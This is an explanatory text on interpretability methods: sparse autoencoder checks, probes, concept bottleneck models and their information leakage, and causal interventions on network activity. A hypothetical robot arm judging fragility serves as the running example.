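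An autoencoder can rebuild activity accurately without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all common ones. With activity from real language models, autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns stayed random or close to random scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests. For example, they scored 0.87 on how well a language model could explain their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

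### Comparing features with human concepts

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activity of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, as they processed photographs that people had already labelled. One set of photographs shows birds, with labels such as "striped breast", and the other shows everyday scenes, with labels for the objects in them. For each label, a program looked for up to three features where at least one was active when the label applied and none was active otherwise. Autoencoders with more features find more matches by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

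A match can still rest on a proxy. The researchers therefore had an image generator produce pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. There were 2,933 pairs of birds, such as the same bird with a plain breast and a spotted one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, one of which lacked a particular kind of object. If the matched features stand for the concept, they should switch on when it appears and off when it disappears. The score for this is:

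TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed one. Suppose the generator turns 100 plain breasts into spotted ones. The features for "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.35. The features for "plain" switch off in 30 pairs and on in 10, so Δ_rem is −0.20. The score is 0.55 out of a possible 2.

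Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. In one common design, which keeps only the 32 strongest features for each image, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better up to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. For the everyday scenes, the TAPAScore fell in three of the four designs once the dictionary grew large, while the fourth improved up to 2,048 features. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and in one design the largest dictionaries were best for birds. The researchers recommend a moderate size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) suggests a possible reason for the decline. A larger dictionary may replace general concepts with narrower combinations, such as "wine glass on a white tablecloth", instead of adding concepts that the smaller one lacked.

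The paired images are meant to catch cases like one feature matched to "sports ball". The four pictures that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one contained no visible ball. Rare concepts were also a problem. None of the four pictures that most activated the features for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts.

The paired images also have flaws. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their automatic filter had passed, they rejected about 11%. Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it is enough to obscure small differences between autoencoders.

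This kind of test would suit personal space well, because a generator can show the same kitchen with the arm 20 cm and then 60 cm from a person's face. Fragility is harder to test this way, because a glass tumbler and a plastic one can look the same, and changing the tumbler to steel also changes its transparency.

### Probing before and after a lesson

Before teaching a robot "fragile", a researcher can check whether a probe can already tell fragile objects from others using the activations of the robot's network. If a probe trained and tested on balanced sets of objects gets 90% right, the researcher probably only needs to give the robot a word for the distinction or show how much it matters. If the probe gets 52%, the robot may need another sensor, a new feature or further training, although a linear probe can't rule out that the information is there in another form. *Probing Visual Concepts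 in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) similarly compares probes with the models' own answers, and distinguishes perceptual failures from cognitive ones, in which the model answers wrongly although a probe can read the information.

For a new word such as "~softland", this check has to come first. A probe on pictures alone gives the same result before and after training, because the other weights stay frozen. It can show whether the system already had a distinction that the word could refer to, but not whether the word refers to it.

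When a lesson changes the weights, the researcher can repeat the measurement with the same test objects, none of which should appear in the lesson. A rise from 60% to 85% would suggest that the lesson made fragility easier to read. With 200 test objects, each figure is uncertain by several points, so a rise from 60% to 65% could be chance. The researcher should also train a new probe after the lesson, because training can move a distinction to a different direction in the activity. The old probe might fail even though the distinction is clearer than before.

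As a control, the researcher can give a second copy of the robot the same pictures with the labels "fragile" and "sturdy" shuffled at random. If fragility becomes equally readable in both copies, the improvement came from more practice with kitchen objects, not from the teacher's labels.

The researcher should also probe several layers of the network, including those just before the motor commands. In the robot arms that answered questions by placing a cube, the answer became harder to read towards the last layers. If fragility becomes readable only in the middle layers, the arm may still grip the wine glass as hard as before.

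## Testing whether the system uses the concept

A probe can sometimes detect fragility in a robot's network even when the robot chooses its grip based on an object's location in the kitchen. To find out whether the robot uses fragility, a tester has to change the network's fragility value, keep everything else the same and watch whether the grip changes. This is easiest when the designers have represented fragility as a number that people can see and edit.

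### Correcting a concept score

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built models with two parts. The first part turns an image into scores for named concepts, and the second computes the decision from those scores alone. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from scores for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Another identified bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change its score, and the model recomputes the grade.

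A robot arm could work the same way. Suppose it computes its grip in newtons as 20 − 15 × fragility. It gives the mug with the glued handle a fragility score of 0.1, so it would grip the mug with 18.5 newtons. If the owner changes the score to 1, the grip falls to 5 newtons without any new training.

The design had little effect on accuracy. On an arthritis scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 with a bottleneck and 0.44 without one. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Replacing two of the ten X-ray scores with the values radiologists had recorded lowered the typical error to about 0.3.

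But corrections only help if the scores measure the concepts they are named after. When Koh and colleagues trained both parts together and gave little weight to getting the concepts right, correcting the scores made the grades slightly worse. They also point out that a correction changes the model's score, not the knee itself. If swelling usually accompanies severe arthritis, correcting the swelling score can improve the grade even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis. Similarly, changing the fragility score can show whether the arm's grip depends on it, but not what makes glasses break.

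### How a score of 0.61 can identify an egg

Suppose the first part of the arm's model produces these scores, and anything above 0.5 counts as fragile:

| Object | Fragility score | Grip in newtons |
|---|---|---|
| wine glass | 0.64 | 8 |
| egg | 0.61 | 3 |
| mug | 0.12 | 18 |

All three scores are on the correct side of 0.5, but the second part has learned that 0.64 means a wine glass and 0.61 means an egg. Researchers call this leakage, because the score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. The owner sees two nearly equal scores and can't tell why the grips differ so much. If they raise the egg's score to 0.64 to be safe, the arm squeezes the egg harder.

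*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the decision from extra information about other concepts. It defines both with mutual information, I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A score leaks information about the decision if:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the score, C is the true label and Y is the correct decision. If the arm handles only wine glasses and eggs, equally often, the true label is always "fragile" and gives 0 bits about the correct grip. The score identifies which of the two objects the arm is holding, so it gives 1 bit, all of which is leakage.

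Two groups found in 2021 that a model's concept scores can carry information beyond the concept itself. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained arthritis models with a single concept score each. When they trained the part that predicts the concept together with the part that uses it, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A model that received the true value of the same concept did worse, with errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The predicted scores could only do better than the true values by carrying extra information. Training the two parts separately removed most of this advantage.

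But separate training doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that included neither digit. The true labels were therefore always "no", so they couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two scores classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy. The scores reflect how much each image looks like a 4 or a 5, which varies among the other digits.

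Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would erase the difference between 0.61 and 0.64, but the rounded scores could still carry a lot of information if there were enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found this with yes-or-no concepts that had no meaning. Twenty yes-or-no scores have more than a million possible combinations.

### Removing leakage or training around it

High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) tests whether models can identify an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. An ordinary bottleneck model predicted all the concepts perfectly and got the shape right 99.9% of the time. With the paper's strictest version of the model, which blocks leakage, this fell to 24.9%, so nearly all of the original success had come from leaked information.

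Their method gives each yes-or-no concept a fixed target, 3 if it applies and −3 if it doesn't, and penalises the network when a score differs from its target. It also adds random noise to the scores, which masks small differences such as the one between the egg and the wine glass. These changes made corrections more reliable, whereas correcting several scores in an ordinary bottleneck model could increase its errors. However, accuracy on a bird task fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

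*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to ignore things that matter. For example, an arm with scores only for fragility and weight couldn't take into account that a glass is wet. Espinosa Zarlenga instead lets the extra information through and trains the model to decide correctly when its concept scores are replaced with the true ones. With 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled values, such a model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. It also responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five values that most influenced its decision about a species were concepts that were also in the top five for the model without leakage.

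This is a good design if the owner mainly wants the arm to obey corrections. It is less useful for learning what the arm does when nobody corrects it, because any of the 500 unlabelled values could stand for "on the top shelf". A tester who wants to know what the grip depends on would have to examine those values too.

### Good decisions from meaningless scores

Training a bottleneck normally requires concept labels for every image. To avoid this, researchers can leave a trained network unchanged and add a layer that computes concept scores from its activity. The labels for that layer come from a different collection of images or from a vision-language model. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned scores with randomly weighted sums of the activity. With enough of these sums, the final decisions were nearly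 as accurate as with the learned scores.

For example, suppose the activity is two numbers, a and b, and the random scores are s = 2a + b and t = a − b. The next part of the model can recover a as (s + t)/3 and b as (s − 2t)/3, so the scores preserve all the information in the activity. An engineer could name s "fragile" and t "heavy", and the arm would work just as well.

Schmalwasser and colleagues describe two ways learned scores can also end up with the wrong meaning. The images used to teach the concept may look unlike those in the task, as when a network learns "striped" from fabric patterns and then has to find striped triangles. The labels may also contain systematic mistakes, for example if a vision-language model labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water. As with the machine-made labels for personal space, random mistakes do much less harm.

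To show this, the researchers used artificial images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They let one classifier learn its own rule for turning the scores into one of 36 answers. Then they replaced it with the correct rule, which works only if each score means what its name says:

| How the scores were taught | Learned rule | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| task images, true labels | 100% | 100% |
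| task images, a quarter of the labels randomly wrong | 100% | 98% |
| very different images, true labels | 100% | 21% |
| task images, labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. The learned rule hid the failures completely, because it could adapt to whatever the scores measured. An owner can apply the same test to the arm by replacing its learned rule with a simple handwritten one, such as "grip lightly if fragility is above 0.5".

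The researchers also propose measures that don't rely on the final decisions. To detect unsuitable teaching images, they train a classifier to tell them apart from task images and calculate:

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is wrong 5% of the time, d is 1.8, a sign that the concept may not carry over. In the tests, d had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors, and calculating it requires no concept labels for the task. For systematic label mistakes, the researchers measure the size of the mistakes and their correlation with the network's activity, which requires some true labels. The correlation with activity is a poor guide by itself. Of the three labelling models compared, Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation but produced the 4% result.

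Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, look at how a network organises the units behind each score. They sort the units into groups with similar activity and calculate a score for what they call concept integrity:

CIS = √(GC × CC)

GC is high when the units in a group all respond mainly to the same concept. CC is the share of a concept's relevant units that belong to its main group. On bird photographs, an ordinary bottleneck model had a GC of 0.610 and a CC of 0.409, giving an integrity of 0.50. A richer design predicted both concepts and species more accurately, but its integrity was only 0.36 because each concept's units were scattered across groups.

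Training the ordinary model to form tidier groups raised its integrity to 0.62. When the researchers hid the background, its accuracy on species fell by 41.5%, compared with 44.9% without that training. The difference was larger for photographs of animals, where accuracy fell by 28.6% instead of 40.0%. These figures come from single training runs, and Huang and colleagues say the results show an association rather than a cause. The integrity score also depends on the number of groups, falling from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64.

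In one useful test, the researchers deliberately set concept scores to wrong values. If the system's decisions depend on the scores, they should get worse. If a robot arm still grips an egg gently after someone sets the egg's fragility score to 0, it must be getting the information some other way.

### Changing a value inside an ordinary network

Most robots have no named scores to edit, so the tester has to change the network's activity along a concept vector. Suppose a layer has two numbers, and the vector for fragility is v = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The activity is (6, 2) for a glass and (−1, 3) for a plastic tumbler. Multiplying each by v and adding up gives a fragility value of 6 for the glass and 1 for the tumbler. The tester can then make three kinds of change to the glass's activity:

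| Change | Calculation | New activity | New fragility value |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove | (6, 2) − 6v | (1.2, −1.6) | 0 |
| add | (6, 2) + 2v | (7.6, 3.2) | 8 |
| swap in the tumbler's value | (6, 2) − 5v | (2, −1) | 1 |

The network then continues from the new activity. Before running the network, the tester should write down what ought to change and what ought to stay the same. With the tumbler's value, the arm should grip the glass more firmly but still pick up the right object and take the same route. If it also reaches for the wrong object, the vector represents more than fragility, or the change has disrupted the network. Changes of the same size in random directions show how much disruption to expect from the size of the change alone.

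Some researchers have already moved robots this way. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that internal concepts such as "slow" causally affect the matching movements. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes later work of this kind and derives its own vector from a robot's successful and failed attempts. Fragility is a harder case than "slow" because it doesn't name a movement and should affect grip, speed and stacking in different ways.

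*Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) identified 16 concepts in a network that classifies images of faces as real or fake. When the researchers copied all 16 values from one image's activity into another's, the network gave the first image's answer 87.3% of the time. Changing selected values also corrected 99.8% of the network's mistakes. But there were only two possible answers, so some agreement would occur by chance. Activity in the layer they changed also varied mainly in about 25 directions, so replacing 16 values may replace most of what the layer passes on. The result shows that the 16 values together strongly influence the network's answer, but not that any one of them has the meaning its name suggests.

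### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence with a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The steps are association, intervention and counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one step doesn't justify a claim on the next. Applied to the arm, the ladder looks like this:

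| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| a probe reads fragility from a layer | the layer contains information about fragility | whether the grip depends on it |
| changing the value changes the grip | this change affects the grip in the conditions tested | whether the arm normally works this way, and whether it would in another kitchen |
| with a different value, the arm would not have broken this glass | the value made the difference on this occasion | whether it would for other glasses |

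The last kind of evidence is hard to get because the tester has to say exactly what stays the same in the imagined case. In a simulator, they can return to the moment before the grasp and change only the fragility value. They can't do this with a real arm, because the glass is already broken.

Joshi and colleagues also warn against confusing a sufficient cause with a necessary one. If raising the fragility value makes the arm grip lightly, that value is enough to produce a light grip. But something else may also produce it, such as the word "glass" in the instruction. The tester should therefore remove the value as well. If the arm still grips lightly, the light grip has another cause.

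A vector that makes the arm grip an object gently might represent "weak grip" instead of fragility, so control over a behaviour doesn't prove that the network represents the concept. A fragility vector should also make the arm put the object down softly and keep heavy pans off it, whereas a "weak grip" vector would affect only the grip.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

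### Swapping the values of a glass and a tumbler

Suppose the arm has to carry a glass from a shelf and a clear plastic tumbler of the same shape from beside the sink, and has tapped both to identify the material. An arm that uses fragility, or a proxy for it, might grip the glass with 5 newtons and the tumbler with 15, while an arm that uses neither might grip both with 10. The tester then swaps the fragility values of the two objects and repeats the task in a simulator.

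This pair cannot separate fragility from "made of glass", because a vector for either would give the two objects different values. The tester therefore adds an egg from the shelf and a wooden egg from beside the sink. Neither is made of glass, but only one is fragile. The possible explanations predict these grips, in newtons, after the swaps:

| What the grip depends on | Glass | Tumbler | Egg | Wooden egg |
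|---|---|---|---|---|
| fragility | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| "made of glass", which the vector measures by mistake | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| "on the shelf", while the fragility value goes unused | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| neither the concept nor a proxy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the second case, the arm already gripped both eggs with 15 newtons before the swap, so an ordinary test on an egg would also have revealed the problem. A probe would miss the problem only in the third case, where the network contains an accurate fragility value. Swapping that value does nothing, but moving the tumbler to the shelf makes the arm grip it lightly. In the last case, the arm already gripped everything with 10 newtons before the swaps, which make no difference.

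Real results will be less clear. If the grip on the glass rises only from 5 to 10 newtons, part of the effect probably comes through another route. The network processes a new camera image at every step of the movement, and each new image restores the old value, so the tester has to repeat the swap at every step. Grip also varies between runs, so the tester has to run each condition enough times to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

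The same approach works for personal space. The tester can take the closeness value from a scene where the arm is 20 cm from someone's face and insert it when the arm is 60 cm away. The arm should then move away. If it only slows down, the value affects speed but not distance.

### When the change itself is unnatural

A swap can create a combination of values that never occurs when the network runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose a layer's activity always stays within a distance of 1 from the centre. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The researchers found such departures from normal activity with three common intervention methods.

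Some departures are harmless because they don't affect the later layers. Others can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Suppose a unit switches on only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. Inside the circle, the sum is at most about 1.41, so the unit is always off. At (1, 1), the sum is 2, so the unit switches on. If the unit happens to loosen the grip, the tester sees the predicted result, even though the unit is never on when the arm handles a real glass.

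The danger is greater when researchers train a vector until swaps produce the expected behaviour, because the training can find such a route. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by also training the changed activity to stay close to natural activity. They call this a first step, since it discourages harmless departures from natural activity as well as harmful ones.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the danger by planting hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", searches trained with the easily visible kinds of route in place relied on them for 81% to 100% of their successes. Two common measures of distance from natural activity did not help to spot these cases, scoring between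 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In a better check, Liu and Chen force each unit after the intervention to stay within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision disappears. Suppose an intervention favours "she" by 6 points, the restriction reduces this to 2, and a typical margin is 5. The loss is then (6 − 2)/5 = 0.8, a strong sign of an unnatural route. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden routes pushed individual units out of their normal range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

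In unmodified versions of three of the models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed this sign. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task showed it when the researchers excluded the most obvious directions from the search. The objection is therefore a good reason to check each result, but not to give up interventions. The researchers didn't test a robot, so the low rates may not hold for a robot arm.

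A tester can reduce the risk by swapping values between real objects instead of adding large multiples of a vector. They can also put a real tumbler where the glass was and compare the later layers' activity with the activity the swap produced. If the grip is the same but the activity is very different, the swap probably worked by a route the arm doesn't normally use.
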